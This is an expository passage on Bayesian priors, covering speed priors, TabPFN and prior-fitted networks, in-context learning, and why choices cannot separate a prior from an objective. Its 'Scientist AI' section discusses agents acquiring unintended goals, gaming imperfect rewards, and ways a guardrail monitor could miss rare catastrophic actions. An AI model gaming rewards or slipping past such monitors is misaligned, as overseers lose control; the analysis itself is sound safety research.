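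Mingard and colleagues reported a similar result in 2025, which Sterkenburg discusses. They set the parameters of a network at random and recorded which logical function it computed. They measured each function's complexity with a standard file-compression method and found that its probability fell roughly as 2^(−complexity). The result hardly changed when they drew the parameters from a different distribution.

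Based on findings like these, Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, recommends a very flexible hypothesis space with a mild preference for simple solutions, instead of a small space that excludes everything else. Goldblum, Wilson and colleagues tried this by fitting a high-degree polynomial with a ridge penalty that grew with the degree of each term. It did at least as well as a low-degree polynomial when data were scarce and as well as an unpenalised high-degree one when data were plentiful. Such a prior also avoids the failure of Tenenbaum's number-game model, which could never learn "powers of two except 32".

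None of this shows that the preference for simplicity is correct in general. Sterkenburg points out that every prior favours short descriptions in some language, because we can always invent a language that gives short descriptions to whatever the prior makes probable. Mingard and colleagues found that their networks share a particular bias with one compression method, and that this bias suits much real data. Sterkenburg thinks this finding could be significant, but sees no gain in calling the bias an approximation of Solomonoff's prior. He would rather know which kinds of data it suits.

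Ebtekar and colleagues agree with him here, although they take the other side of the debate about Solomonoff. They accept that real data are simple in some sense, but ask what that simplicity is relative to, and they note that the counting argument also applies to any appeal to past success. The evidence for the networks' bias is therefore the same kind as the evidence for the pen-stroke prior in Omniglot. Each worked on data that nobody had used to design it, which is a good reason to expect it to work on similar data.

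### The speed prior

Solomonoff's prior ignores how long a program runs, and this is what makes it incomputable. However long a program has run without printing x, it may still do so and add its full weight to M(x). In 2002, Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a speed prior that also penalises running time. Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, studied it along with a variant of their own:

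S(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)) / t(p, x)

Here t(p, x) is the number of steps that program p takes to print x. Doubling the running time lowers a program's weight as much as adding one bit to its length, so a program that needs 1,000 steps is weighted as if it were about ten bits longer. A program that hasn't printed x after a million steps can add at most a millionth of its original weight. The computer can therefore bound the total weight still to be added and stop once the answer is accurate enough.

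The penalty worsens predictions only slightly if a fast program generates the data. Suppose a 100-bit program takes n² steps to print n outcomes. Solomonoff's learner would have a total log loss of at most 100 bits. The penalty raises that bound to 100 + 2 log₂ n bits, which is about 120 for a thousand outcomes and 140 for a million.

Schmidhuber's version penalises length twice as heavily, with weights of roughly 2^(−2ℓ(p)) / t(p, x). This makes the prior faster to compute, but it also makes results harder to prove when the data are partly random. The table gives upper limits on the time needed to approximate the prior to within any fixed percentage. "Fast sequences" are those that some program prints in polynomial time.

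| | Schmidhuber's prior | Filan and colleagues' prior |
|---|---|---|
| Time for an arbitrary sequence | Exponential | Doubly exponential |
| Time for a fast sequence | Polynomial | Exponential |
| Errors in n predictions of a fast sequence | Order of log n | Order of log n |
| Excess loss when a tractable random source produces n outcomes | Unknown | At most of order √(n log n) |

Neither prior is computable in polynomial time for every sequence, and the proof adds a time limit to Putnam's argument. If a polynomial-time method existed, a computer could use it to build, also in polynomial time, a sequence in which each symbol is the one the prior considers less likely. A learner with that prior would be wrong at every step. This contradicts the result that the learner makes only about log n errors on such fast sequences. Filan and colleagues observe that the same holds for Solomonoff's prior.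 Each of these priors succeeds on a whole class of sequences, so it cannot itself be computed within the limits that define that class.

Penalising running time therefore makes an impossible computation possible, but not practical. The standard procedure works in phases and halves a program's share of the time for every extra bit of length. A 100-bit program gets its first step in phase 100, and completing that phase takes more than 10³² steps in total. The polynomial time in the table doesn't show this because the steps are absorbed into a constant that grows exponentially with the length of the program. The speed prior doesn't remove the arbitrariness either, because both length and running time depend on the machine. Someone also has to decide how many bits of penalty to add for each doubling of the running time, and the two versions already weigh length against time differently.

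## Neural networks trained on a prior

It is often easy to simulate data from a prior even when nobody can compute the posterior. In QMR-DT, for example, a computer can simulate a patient quickly, but working back from findings to diseases is hard. Researchers can simulate millions of patients and train a neural network to infer the diseases from the findings. Training takes a lot of computation, but it happens only once, and the finished network answers each new problem quickly. This is called amortised inference because the computation used in training is spread over many later problems.

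### Hiding a label and guessing it

Müller, Hollmann and colleagues (2021), in *Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference*, introduced a general form of this idea, the prior-data fitted network. Theirs is a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, and it takes a whole data set as its input. Training repeats five steps:

1. Draw a hypothesis from the prior.
2. Use the hypothesis to simulate a data set.
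3. Hide one of the labels, which are the values to predict.
4. Give the network the rest of the data and have it state a probability for each possible value of the hidden label.
5. Compute the log loss on the true value and adjust the network's parameters slightly to reduce it.

A network could be trained on simulated tosses of the coin with a flat prior, where each data set has four tosses and the fourth is hidden. In a million data sets, the first three tosses are all heads about 250,000 times, and the fourth is heads in about 200,000 of those. If the network outputs 0.8 after three heads, its average log loss in these cases is 0.72 bits. The loss would be 0.79 bits for an output of 0.9, and 0.94 for 0.53, which the humped prior gives. Training therefore pushes the output towards 0.8, the same number Bayes' rule gives, without anyone applying the rule.

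The general proof is short. Let D be the visible data, x the row whose label y is missing, and q the network's stated probabilities. The average loss over all simulated data sets is

Σ P(x, D) [ −Σ P(y | x, D) log q(y | x, D) ]

where the first sum runs over x and D and the second over y. For each x and D, the expression in brackets exceeds the loss from answering P(y | x, D) itself by

Σ P(y | x, D) log [ P(y | x, D) / q(y | x, D) ]

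This excess is never negative. Since log t is at most t − 1, the same sum with the fraction turned upside down is at most Σ q − Σ P, which is 1 − 1 = 0. The excess is zero only if q equals P(y | x, D), so no predictor can do better than that. By the laws of probability,

P(y | x, D) = Σₕ P(y | x, h) P(h | x, D)

This is the average of the hypotheses' predictions, weighted by their posterior probabilities. Training never computes a posterior or the denominator of Bayes' rule. It needs only a prior that a computer can sample from.

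The proof describes the best possible predictor, which a real network only approximates. Müller and his co-authors first tried Gaussian processes, a family of priors over smooth curves for which the exact prediction is known, and the network's predictions were almost indistinguishable from the exact ones. They then made some settings of the prior unknown, which rules out an exact formula. The network came closer to the posterior prediction than two standard approximations did. It was more than 200 times faster than one and at least 1,000 times faster than the other, a form of Markov chain Monte Carlo.

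### TabPFN

In *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model* (*Nature*, 2025), Hollmann, Müller and colleagues applied the method to tables, such as patient records with one row per patient and one column per measurement. Their network is called TabPFN.

TabPFN's prior is a simulator of tables. It randomly chooses the size of the table and a network of causes, with arrows like those in QMR-DT. Noise enters at the variables that have no causes and travels along the arrows, where small neural networks, decision trees and rules for forming categories transform it. The simulator then picks some variables as columns and another as the label. It also distorts scales and deletes values to imitate defects in real tables. Training doesn't require the probability that this process assigns to a given table, which nobody could write down.

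The researchers trained TabPFN on about 100 million simulated tables, which took two weeks on eight consumer graphics cards. They tested it on 57 real data sets with at most 10,000 rows, 500 columns and 10 categories. Its strongest single competitor was CatBoost, which adds up the predictions of many small decision trees and has to be trained from scratch on each table. In the scores below, the best method on each data set gets 1 and the worst gets 0.

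| | Predicting categories, default settings | Predicting categories, tuned | Predicting numbers, default settings | Predicting numbers, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN | 0.939 | 0.952 | 0.923 | 0.968 |
| CatBoost | 0.752 | 0.822 | 0.872 | 0.875 |

Tuning could take up to four hours per data set. With default settings, TabPFN took 2.8 seconds on average to predict categories and beat every competitor, including AutoGluon, which combines many tuned models and scored 0.914 after four hours. TabPFN also matched CatBoost's default accuracy with half the rows, so on these tables its prior helped about as much as doubling the data.

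Training for two weeks on eight cards takes 2,688 card-hours. If the network saves four hours of tuning on each new table, and an hour on a card counts the same as an hour of tuning, the time saved equals the training time after about 670 tables. *The Future of Bayesian Prediction Is Prior-Fitted* (2025) describes this as the main attraction of such networks, since computing power is often plentiful where data are scarce. But individual predictions are slow. With 10,000 rows and 10 columns, TabPFN takes 0.2 seconds to predict one new case, about a thousand times as long as CatBoost.

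### Tests on other tables

The scores above don't show how large the differences are, because the worst method gets 0 even if all the methods are almost equally accurate. Shaktah, Gustav and colleagues (2026) reported unscaled differences in *Established machine learning matches tabular foundation models in clinical predictions*, which compared TabPFN 2.5 with twelve established methods on twelve medical tasks, such as predicting whether a cancer patient would survive for five years. Their measure was the probability that a model ranks a random patient with the outcome above a random patient without it. TabPFN did better than the best established method on two tasks and worse on ten, but most differences were within 0.02. Its median running time was 5.5 times as long.

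This comparison was somewhat unfavourable to TabPFN because it used the best of twelve rivals in each task. Some tables were also very large, with up to 139,528 patients, while version 2.5 supports up to 100,000 rows. But TabPFN didn't show a consistent advantage in the 21 earlier clinical comparisons that Shaktah and colleagues list either. Seven favoured TabPFN, seven favoured established methods, and seven gave mixed results.

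A broader test suggests where the prior fits badly. *Beyond IID* (2026), some of whose authors work at TabPFN's developer, Prior Labs, compared eleven methods on 142 data sets. These networks did best on small tables whose test rows were a random sample of all the rows. Older methods did best on very large tables and on grouped data, where a model might have to predict outcomes for a hospital absent from the training rows.

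The developers responded partly by changing the prior. Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) describes a version for tables of up to a million rows and 6,000 columns, with a simulator that now produces more realistic grouped data, very wide tables and columns with many categories. Prior Labs reports that the new family of models ranks first on seven benchmarks. The new version matches the best older methods on grouped data with up to 100,000 rows, but when larger tables are included, carefully tuned conventional neural networks still do better on grouped data and on predictions about later periods.

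TabPFN's developers therefore engineer its prior and revise it when real data expose a weakness, so it no longer represents what anyone believes about tables. This makes it less arbitrary than the numbers 20 and 20 in the coin example, because a bad choice shows up as bad predictions. But the evidence for the prior comes from the benchmark tables, which a hospital's unusual records may not resemble.

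### How closely the network matches the posterior

Hülskamp, Kobialka and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Do Prior-Data Fitted Networks Amortize Bayesian Inference?*, separate three sources of error:

| Error | Cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Prior error | Real tables differ from simulated ones | A better simulator |
| Context error | A finite table leaves the truth uncertain, even for an exact Bayesian | More rows |
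| Amortisation error | The network's answer differs from the exact posterior prediction | More training, a larger network, or averaging several networks |

Measuring the third error requires the exact answer, which nobody can compute for the priors in current use. Hülskamp and colleagues therefore built a simpler prior that kept the realistic columns of a modern simulator but generated the labels using a small neural network with random weights. They could then approximate the posterior closely with long Markov chain Monte Carlo runs, using 24 chains for each table. The trained network was only slightly worse than this reference, and a small share of test rows accounted for most of the difference.

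For a full-scale prior, they trained several copies of a network on separate simulated data and counted how often the copies chose different labels on real tables. If every copy matched the posterior, the copies would always agree. In one comparison, disagreement fell quickly until each copy had seen about 10,000 simulated tables, but far more training then reduced it only from 9.1 to 7.6 percent. Making the networks six times as large reduced it from 7.5 to 5.9 percent. The remaining errors probably fall on inputs that are rare under the prior, because these contribute little to the training loss. Averaging several copies helped at every network size they tested.

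An exact Bayesian with a non-zero prior for the truth usually approaches it as data accumulate, as the two coin learners did after 400 tosses. A trained network has no such guarantee. *Pre-trained Tabular Foundation Models as Versatile Summary Networks for Neural Posterior Estimation* (2026) cites Thomas Nagler's result that the symmetries built into these networks don't ensure convergence when new tasks differ arbitrarily from the training tasks. In *Uncertainty Quantification for Prior-Data Fitted Networks using Martingale Posteriors*, Nagler and Rügamer (2025) add that we can describe the networks without reference to Bayes, as predictors tuned in advance.

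### Where the hard computation went

*Seldon TFM family* (2026), a report on a competing group of models, calls the exact posterior prediction intractable for any realistic prior. Yet the time for one pass through the original TabPFN grows with the square of the number of rows and columns. This is consistent with the hardness results because they concern methods that are right in every case, and TabPFN may be wrong.

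Unlimited training would not remove this restriction. If networks whose size grew polynomially with the size of the problem could solve every constraint puzzle, then every NP problem would have polynomial-size circuits, which complexity theorists generally assume is false.

Training gives the network good average performance over the simulator's output. A type of table that the simulator produces once in a billion draws has about a 90 percent chance of never appearing among 100 million training tables. The network may still handle it well by generalizing from similar tables, but training does not guarantee this.

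The Gittins index and Quickscore were fast because their priors assumed that treatments or diseases were independent. TabPFN's prior only has to be easy to simulate, so it can do without that kind of assumption. Most of the computation that each table would otherwise require happens in advance, during training. Nobody has yet explained what property of ordinary tables lets a network of moderate size do so well on them.

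### Learning a prior from related tasks

TabPFN uses a prior written by hand. A learner can also estimate a prior from earlier tasks, an approach that Jonathan Baxter analysed in the 1990s. In his model, all tasks come from the same unknown prior, and the learner starts with a set of candidate priors. After enough tasks, Bayesian inference identifies the right one. Learning several tasks together helps most when the learner knows little about the true prior but a few numbers are enough to describe it.

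Suppose, for example, that someone tosses a thousand coins from one mint three times each. If the mint's coins follow the flat Beta(1,1) prior, about 250 will show three heads, and if they follow the humped Beta(20,20), about 134 will. The prior is then a hypothesis that data can support or refute, whereas three tosses of a single coin can't show which prior is better. The learner still has to assume that the next coin comes from the same mint, and to decide which priors to consider.

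Neural networks can learn from related tasks without representing the candidate priors explicitly. McCoy and Griffiths (2025), in *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks*, used this to transfer a prior from a Bayesian model to a network. Their prior covers formal languages, which are sets of strings that follow a rule. The rule "one or more copies of AB", for instance, gives AB, ABAB, ABABAB and so on. The prior builds rules at random from a small stock of operations, such as joining and repeating, and gives simpler rules higher probability. Training then has four steps:

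1. Draw a language from the prior.
2. Copy the network and train the copy on some strings from that language.
3. Test the copy on other strings from the same language.
4. Adjust the original network's parameters so that a fresh copy would have learned the language better.

After 25,000 rounds, the network has a starting point from which it learns new languages quickly. Unlike TabPFN, it still has to adjust its parameters for each new task.

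McCoy and Griffiths tested the network on 56 languages that Yuan Yang and Steven Piantadosi had used for a Bayesian learner. An ordinary network of the same design needed about ten times as many strings as the Bayesian learner to reach a given score. The network with the distilled prior needed nearly as few as the Bayesian learner. It also took at most five minutes per language, whereas the Bayesian learner took between one minute and seven days. It could also learn some English grammar from 8.6 million words of parents' speech to children, which is intractable for the Bayesian learner.

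*Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks"* (Tarshish and colleagues, 2026) disputes that the network acquired the prior. The score in these tests compares only the 25 most frequent strings, so Tarshish and colleagues examined longer strings. In one of the languages, each string is some number of As followed by the same number of Bs. After learning this language, the network should predict the end of the string exactly when the numbers match.

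| Training strings | Score on the 25 most frequent strings | Largest n with the end in the right place |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.68 | 51 |
| 100 | 0.84 | 39 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 38 |
| 100,000 | 1.00 | 45 |

From 1,000 strings, the Bayesian learner found the rule, which works for every n. The network had a perfect score but failed on longer strings. Each string in this language has a one-in-three chance of ending at every step, so strings with n above 38 occur about once in five million. The network's average log loss per symbol was about 12 percent above the optimum, so it also did worse on more common strings.

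Well and colleagues also trained the network for longer on each language, and its predictions for new strings got worse. A Bayesian learner normally resists such overfitting because its prior always penalizes complicated rules, but nothing in the network's objective penalizes them during the final training. Supporters of the Bayesian reading can reply that stopping early keeps the parameters near their starting point, much as the ridge penalty keeps coefficients near zero. Researchers have proved this kind of correspondence only for linear regression with a Gaussian prior, and even there the prior is over parameters, not rules.

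Goodale et al. (2025), in *Meta-Learning Neural Mechanisms rather than Bayesian Priors*, explain the benefit differently. They found that training on a single formal language can help as much as training on 5,000, if that language makes the network develop a useful mechanism such as a counter. The network may therefore have acquired reusable mechanisms rather than a preference for simple rules. On either account, it learned from far fewer examples than an ordinary network. The dispute is about whether the person who writes the prior can predict which inductive bias the network will acquire.

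### Language models and examples in a prompt

A language model can also learn from a few examples without any change to its parameters. Given the lines "France: Paris" and "Australia: Canberra", it will usually continue "Turkey:" with "Ankara". This is called in-context learning. In 2021, Sang Michael Xie and colleagues proposed that it is implicit Bayesian inference. Documents have hidden themes, and a model trained to predict the next word has to infer the theme from the words so far. A prompt with examples works in the same way:

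P(answer | prompt) = Σ P(answer | theme, prompt) P(theme | prompt), summed over the themes

Examples in a prompt can narrow down which pattern it follows. "France: Paris" fits both "capitals" and "largest cities", but "Australia: Canberra" fits only "capitals", since Sydney is larger. Xie and colleagues proved that in-context learning arises in a simplified setting where every document follows one of a set of hidden patterns, and they reproduced it in small networks trained on artificial text.

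Experiments with known priors suggest that transformers can learn to approximate Bayesian inference. *Dual Operating Modes of In-Context Learning* (2024) reports that transformers trained on synthetic tasks come close to the Bayes-optimal predictor, but less close as the number of task dimensions and prior components increases. In *Universal priors* (2026), a transformer's estimates were very close to the exact Bayesian ones on problems simple enough to compute them. But in these experiments the researchers chose the prior and trained the network on draws from it. A commercial language model's prior, if it has one, results from its huge collection of training text and its training objective, and nobody has written it down.

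In 2024, Fabian Falck, Ziyu Wang and Chris Holmes found a way to test whether such a model is Bayesian without knowing its prior. If the order of the examples carries no information, a Bayesian's current prediction must equal the average of its possible next predictions, weighted by the probability it gives each outcome. This is the martingale property. After three heads in three tosses, the learner with the flat prior gives heads a probability of 4/5. Another head would raise this to 5/6, and a tail would lower it to 4/6. The weighted average is 4/5 × 5/6 + 1/5 × 4/6 = 4/5. If a model also gave heads a probability of 0.8 but would move to 0.9 after a head and 0.7 after a tail, the average would be 0.86, and no prior over interchangeable tosses could produce its predictions. Falck, Wang and Holmes found violations in several language models and concluded that their in-context learning is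 not Bayesian.

This is a strict test. According to *PFN-TS* (2026), TabPFN and a similar network called TabICL don't satisfy the property exactly either, although their developers trained them to approximate a posterior. A violation therefore rules out exact Bayesian inference but not a close approximation. It is also reasonable for a language model to treat order as informative, since it usually is in text. A perfect Bayesian whose prior covered all kinds of documents might suspect a trend in a list of coin tosses and so fail the test.

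More recent experiments give mixed evidence on whether language models follow Bayes' rule. In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (2025), Ritwik Gupta and colleagues found that language models begin with biased expectations about coins but update roughly as the rule requires when the prompt contains enough tosses. They attributed most of the deviation to poor priors rather than faulty updating. Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2026) showed that training language models to imitate Bayesian updating gives them a more general ability to reason with probabilities, which suggests that the models did not already update correctly in every setting.

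Part of the disagreement is about what a Bayesian model is meant to describe. Griffiths et al. (2024) argue that Bayesian models and neural networks belong to different levels of analysis, so a Bayesian model can describe the problem a system solves while a neural network describes the mechanism. On this view, a Bayesian model may predict what a language model does even if nothing inside the network resembles Bayes' rule. But the Bayesian description can be tested only if someone specifies the prior in advance, because otherwise no one can tell a surprising prior from a failure to update.

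### Scientist AI

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Yoshua Bengio and colleagues propose using amortised Bayesian inference to make advanced AI safer. They worry that AI systems trained to act in the world, or to please people, may acquire goals nobody intended. They therefore suggest building a system with no goals, which they call Scientist AI. One part would generate theories that explain the available data, and another would answer questions by averaging over those theories, weighted by their posterior probabilities. Neural networks would approximate both calculations.

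The argument for safety depends on the proof about log loss. For a given prior and data set, each question has one correct posterior probability, so a perfectly trained network cannot choose answers to serve a purpose of its own. More computing power should bring a real network closer to that probability, whereas it may help an agent that maximises an imperfect reward find ways to get the reward without doing what its designers wanted. Bengio and colleagues suggest that scientists could use the system for research. They also suggest that it could act as a guardrail for other AI systems, estimating the probability that a proposed action would cause harm and blocking the action if the estimate is too high.

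The first difficulty is that approximation errors tend to fall on rare inputs, such as those that lead to catastrophe. Suppose one action in a million is disastrous, and the network gives it a harm probability of 0.001 when the correct value is close to 1. The log loss on that action is about 10 bits, but this adds only 0.00001 bits to the average loss, so the network could still look almost perfectly trained. Averaging several networks, or blocking an action if any plausible theory predicts harm, would reduce the risk but cause more false alarms.

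Even an exact posterior can lead to bad predictions if none of the hypotheses it covers is true, as it did for Grünwald and van Ommen's learner. A system that reasons about the whole world needs a far larger hypothesis space, and no computer can use the universal prior that would cover everything.

A system without goals can also become part of a system that has them. Someone could repeatedly ask it which action is most likely to achieve some aim and then take that action. Its predictions may also change events, as when a forecast of a bank's collapse leads customers to withdraw their money. Training on fixed past data gives a network no direct incentive to make such forecasts come true, but rewarding it for the accuracy of its published forecasts would create one.

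A guardrail also needs a definition of harm and a limit on its probability, and the posterior doesn't provide either. A limit of one in a thousand would block much ordinary surgery if any medical complication counted as harm, but would allow an action with a one-in-two-thousand chance of killing millions of people if only deaths on that scale counted.

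## Why choices cannot separate a prior from an objective

A person deciding whether to take an umbrella needs a probability of rain and a measure of how bad each outcome would be. Suppose Anna gives rain a probability of 0.2. She assigns a loss of 10 to getting wet, 1 to carrying an umbrella on a dry day, and 0 to every other outcome. Ben gives rain a probability of 0.5. He minds getting wet less than Anna does and carrying an unneeded umbrella more, so his losses are 4 and 1.6.

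| | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss without the umbrella | 0.2 × 10 = 2.0 | 0.5 × 4 = 2.0 |
| Expected loss with the umbrella | 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 | 0.5 × 1.6 = 0.8 |

Both take the umbrella, and by the same margin. Someone who watches them leave the house can't tell that they disagree about the weather.

### Only the product affects the choice

After seeing data x, a Bayesian picks the action a with the lowest value of

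Σₕ P(h) P(x | h) L(h, a)

This is the posterior expected loss multiplied by P(x), which is the same for every action. The prior P(h) and the loss L(h, a) enter only as a product. Now choose any positive number c(h) for each hypothesis, let C be the sum of P(h) × c(h), and define a new prior and a new loss:

P′(h) = P(h) × c(h) / C

L′(h, a) = L(h, a) × C / c(h)

The new prior adds up to 1, and P′(h) × L′(h, a) equals P(h) × L(h, a) for every hypothesis and action. If the likelihoods stay the same, someone with the new prior and loss therefore makes the same choices as someone with the original ones, whatever the data. Ben's numbers are Anna's with c = 2.5 for rain and c = 0.625 for dry weather.

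Suppose the morning sky is clear on 10 percent of rainy days and 60 percent of dry days, and today it is clear. Anna's probability of rain falls to 0.04 and Ben's to 0.14. Her expected loss is now 0.40 without the umbrella and 0.96 with it, and his is 0.57 without it and 1.37 with it. Both of his figures are 1.43 times hers, because he thought a clear sky less likely than she did, so they make the same choice and leave the umbrella at home. Looking at the sky before deciding is also equally useful to them, since it lowers the expected loss from 0.8 to 0.52 for each.

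The same exchange works for the coin learners. A learner with a flat prior gives exactly the same estimates as the one with the Beta(20,20) prior, after any tosses, if its loss is the squared error multiplied by θ¹⁹(1−θ)¹⁹. This learner weights an error about a fair coin roughly 270 million times as heavily as an equal error about a coin that lands heads 90 percent of the time. Few people would admit to such an objective, but the estimates are consistent with it. Even a prior of zero can be exchanged for an objective that gives the hypothesis no weight, since a person may ignore a hypothesis because they think it impossible or because they don't care what happens if it is true.

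This is the basis for the claim that a prior is as arbitrary as an objective. If a person may weigh losses in different circumstances however they like, and only the product of these weights and the prior probabilities affects what they do, then they may in effect choose any positive prior as well.

### Why bets don't settle the matter

Offering Anna and Ben a choice between £1 if it rains and £1 if it doesn't would reveal what they believe only if a pound were worth the same to each of them in any weather. Anna would then choose the bet on dry weather, and Ben would be indifferent. But if Ben values a pound four times as much on a dry day, as the rescaling implies, he will choose the bet on dry weather too.

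Economists call this state-dependent utility. In 1954, Leonard Savage showed that anyone whose preferences satisfy certain axioms acts as if maximising expected utility under a unique prior. Karni (2008), in *A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making*, objects that the prior is unique only by convention. Savage's theory treats a prize as equally valuable in every state of the world, but the axioms don't imply this, and no choice could refute it. Without that convention, the rescaling above gives infinitely many priors that fit the same preferences. Even if a person has probabilities in mind, we can't test whether Savage's method finds them.

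In 1990, Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane used currencies to illustrate the problem. Suppose a dollar will be worth either 100 or 150 yen next year, and an investor is indifferent between receiving a dollar only in the first case and receiving a dollar only in the second. If dollars have a constant value to the investor, each exchange rate has a probability of 0.5. But the investor is also indifferent between 100 yen in the first case and 150 yen in the second. If yen have a constant value, the probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4. The investor's choices don't determine which currency to treat as constant.

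Financial traders routinely use a product of probability and value. Suppose a recession has a probability of 0.25, and investors value an extra pound twice as much in a recession as in a boom. Ignoring interest, a contract that pays £1 in a recession costs 0.25 × 2 / (0.25 × 2 + 0.75 × 1), or £0.40. Traders call 0.40 the risk-neutral probability of a recession. They can use it to price other contracts without knowing how much of it reflects belief about a recession and how much reflects the greater value of money in one.

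### Rubin's weights

The statistician Herman Rubin went further in 1987 and did without the separation altogether. Wechsler (1991), in *Rationality in Rubin's Sense*, describes his axioms as an attempt to find a consistent alternative to Bayesian behaviour by assuming as little as possible. Rubin starts with what a person would choose from each set of available actions, including random mixtures of them. His main requirements are roughly these:

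- The person can choose from any set of one, two or three actions.
- Removing actions the person wouldn't have chosen doesn't change the choice.
- If chance decides which of several problems the person will face, they choose in each problem as if it were the only one.

With two technical axioms about infinite sets and continuity, these give the person a utility function for each known state of the world. A sixth axiom, equivalent to one of Savage's, covers uncertainty about the state. It implies that the person maximises a weighted sum of these utilities:

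U(action) = Σ w(state) × U(action in that state)

Rubin arrived at Bayesian behaviour, but the weights w don't have to be probabilities. The scale of each state's utility function is arbitrary, because doubling all the utilities in one state leaves the choices in that state unchanged. If we also halve that state's weight, the choices under uncertainty stay the same too.

Rubin compared this with a group decision. A committee might maximise a weighted sum of its members' utilities, but if nobody can compare one member's satisfaction with another's, a member's weight means nothing until someone fixes the scale of that member's utility. In the umbrella problem, rainy-day Anna and dry-day Anna are like two committee members. Rubin's result is that people can be consistent without a separate prior, though they are still free to use one or to add an axiom that produces one.

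He also thought that working out one's exact utilities might take an infinitely fast computer, so a person could follow the axioms and still not know their own prior. He therefore worried about how badly things could go if the stated prior was slightly wrong. Bruno de Finetti, one of the founders of subjective probability, had argued instead that a prior is what a person believes and so can't be unknown to them.

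### Choices that would separate them

We can tell Anna and Ben apart with richer evidence. *On State Dependent Preferences and Subjective Probabilities* (Karni, Schmeidler and Vind, 1983) adds preferences under a hypothetical probability distribution. Suppose we ask both people what they would do if the probability of rain were 0.2. Anna says she would take the umbrella, because for her it is worth taking whenever that probability exceeds 0.09. Ben says he would leave it at home, because his threshold is 0.29. Their answers reveal their losses, and we can then use their actual choices to narrow down what they believe. But the method relies on what people say they would do if they held different beliefs.

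Karni's later theory uses only choices, including plans for what to do after each possible observation. It applies when actions affect the outcome, as when exercise can prevent a heart attack. This blocks the rescaling that worked in the umbrella problem, where C was the same for both actions because taking an umbrella doesn't affect the rain. Suppose the probability of a heart attack is 0.2 without exercise and 0.1 with it. With c = 2.5 for a heart attack and 0.625 for none, C is 1 without exercise and 0.81 with it. Because C differs between the actions, the new prior and loss can lead to different choices from the original ones.

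To find the true scale, Karni looks for an insurance policy whose payments exactly make up for each outcome. A person with that policy wouldn't care whether they had a heart attack, so a worrying cholesterol test wouldn't make them more willing to exercise. An observer could in principle identify the policy by this lack of reaction and use it as the prize of constant value that Savage had to assume, which would make the prior unique.

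Attributing the wrong prior and utilities to someone can have practical consequences even when the combination explains all their past choices. Karni cites a result about an insurer that makes this mistake with a customer. When new information arrives, the insurer may offer a policy that the customer accepts but that no longer gives them a reason to take care.

Karni's method needs an enormous set of choices and a payment that makes up for every outcome, which is hard to imagine for death. It also assumes that new information changes what people believe but not how much they value money in a given state of health. Ordinary choices can't separate a prior from an objective when the person can't influence which hypothesis is true, as in guessing the bias of a coin, but this claim is too strong for choices in general.

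### The complete class theorem

Abraham Wald's complete class theorem, from the 1940s, is a common argument for having a prior at all. Suppose Anna can look at the sky before deciding. She has four possible rules:

| Rule | Expected loss if it rains | Expected loss if it stays dry |
|---|---|---|
| Always take the umbrella | 0 | 1 |
| Take it unless the sky is clear | 1 | 0.4 |
| Never take it | 10 | 0 |
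| Take it only if the sky is clear | 9 | 0.6 |

The last rule is inadmissible, because taking the umbrella unless the sky is clear is better in both kinds of weather. The other three are admissible. The theorem links admissible rules to priors as follows:

1. Plot each rule as a point, with its loss in rain on one axis and its loss in dry weather on the other.
2. Add the rules that choose between these four at random. The points now fill a shape with no dents.
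3. Take any admissible rule. No point in the shape is better in one kind of weather and at least as good in the other, so we can draw a straight line through the rule's point that has the whole shape on its far side.
4. Along that line, p × (loss in rain) + (1 − p) × (loss in dry weather) is constant for some p between 0 and 1. No rule has a lower value, so the chosen rule is Bayes-optimal for a prior that gives rain probability p.

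Taking the umbrella unless the sky is clear is optimal for any p from about 0.04 to 0.38. With Ben's losses, the same three rules are admissible, but the range for this rule is 0.15 to 0.71. Admissibility compares the rules separately in rain and in dry weather, so rescaling the losses in either doesn't change which rules are admissible. The prior that the theorem produces sets how much losses in one state count relative to losses in another. It depends on the loss function we started with and need not match what the person believes.

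The theorem also doesn't imply that people should act on the prior they have. Never taking an umbrella is admissible, but by Anna's own numbers its expected loss is 2.0, compared with 0.52 for the best rule.

With infinitely many hypotheses, the result needs further conditions. *On Extended Admissible Procedures and their Nonstandard Bayes Risk* (2016) covers hypotheses that form a compact set, such as all chances of heads from 0 to 1, when each rule's risk varies continuously across them. A rule is then Bayes-optimal for some prior exactly when no other rule beats it by a fixed margin under every hypothesis. But the prior may be absurd. For example, the raw share of heads is Bayes-optimal for someone who is certain that the coin always lands on the same side, because that person expects it to have no error. Their prior gives no prediction for a coin that has shown both sides.

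In other problems, an admissible rule may be only the limit of Bayes-optimal rules. *Admissibility is Bayes optimality with infinitesimals* (2021) removes this exception by allowing prior weights that are greater than zero but smaller than any ordinary positive number. If a class of rules is convex, meaning it contains all mixtures of its members, then every admissible rule in it is Bayes-optimal for a prior that gives some weight to every hypothesis. However, a weight that small is even harder to regard as someone's degree of belief.

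### Probability as a measure of caring

If the weights needn't be beliefs, they might measure concern. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about decision theory, considers this in *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?*. He treats probabilities as weights on possible histories of the world and compares four accounts of what the weights mean:

- One possible world is real, and the weights are beliefs about which one.
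- All possible worlds are real, and the weights are beliefs about which one I am in.
- Some worlds are more real than others, and the weights measure how real each one is.
- All possible worlds are real, and the weights measure how much I care about each one.

Dai objects that the first three accounts give no source for the weights. A prior held before any observation should represent complete ignorance, yet it would still contain information, such as the choice of reference machine in Solomonoff's prior. We could answer that evolution built useful expectations into our genes, but if we trust them because evolution resembles Bayesian updating, then evolution also had to start from a prior. Dai leans towards the fourth account because people find it easier to accept that their values are arbitrary than that their beliefs are.

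A reader objected that this would justify wishful thinking, because if no fact determines the weights, people could care only about worlds in which everything turns out well. Dai replied that people don't choose what they care about in order to feel satisfied, just as they don't assign infinite utility to everything. He asked whether the reader would spend all their money on lottery tickets if shown a watertight proof that all possible worlds are real. If not, he argued, the reader already cares more about worlds that follow simple rules. The reader conceded that this was a good point.

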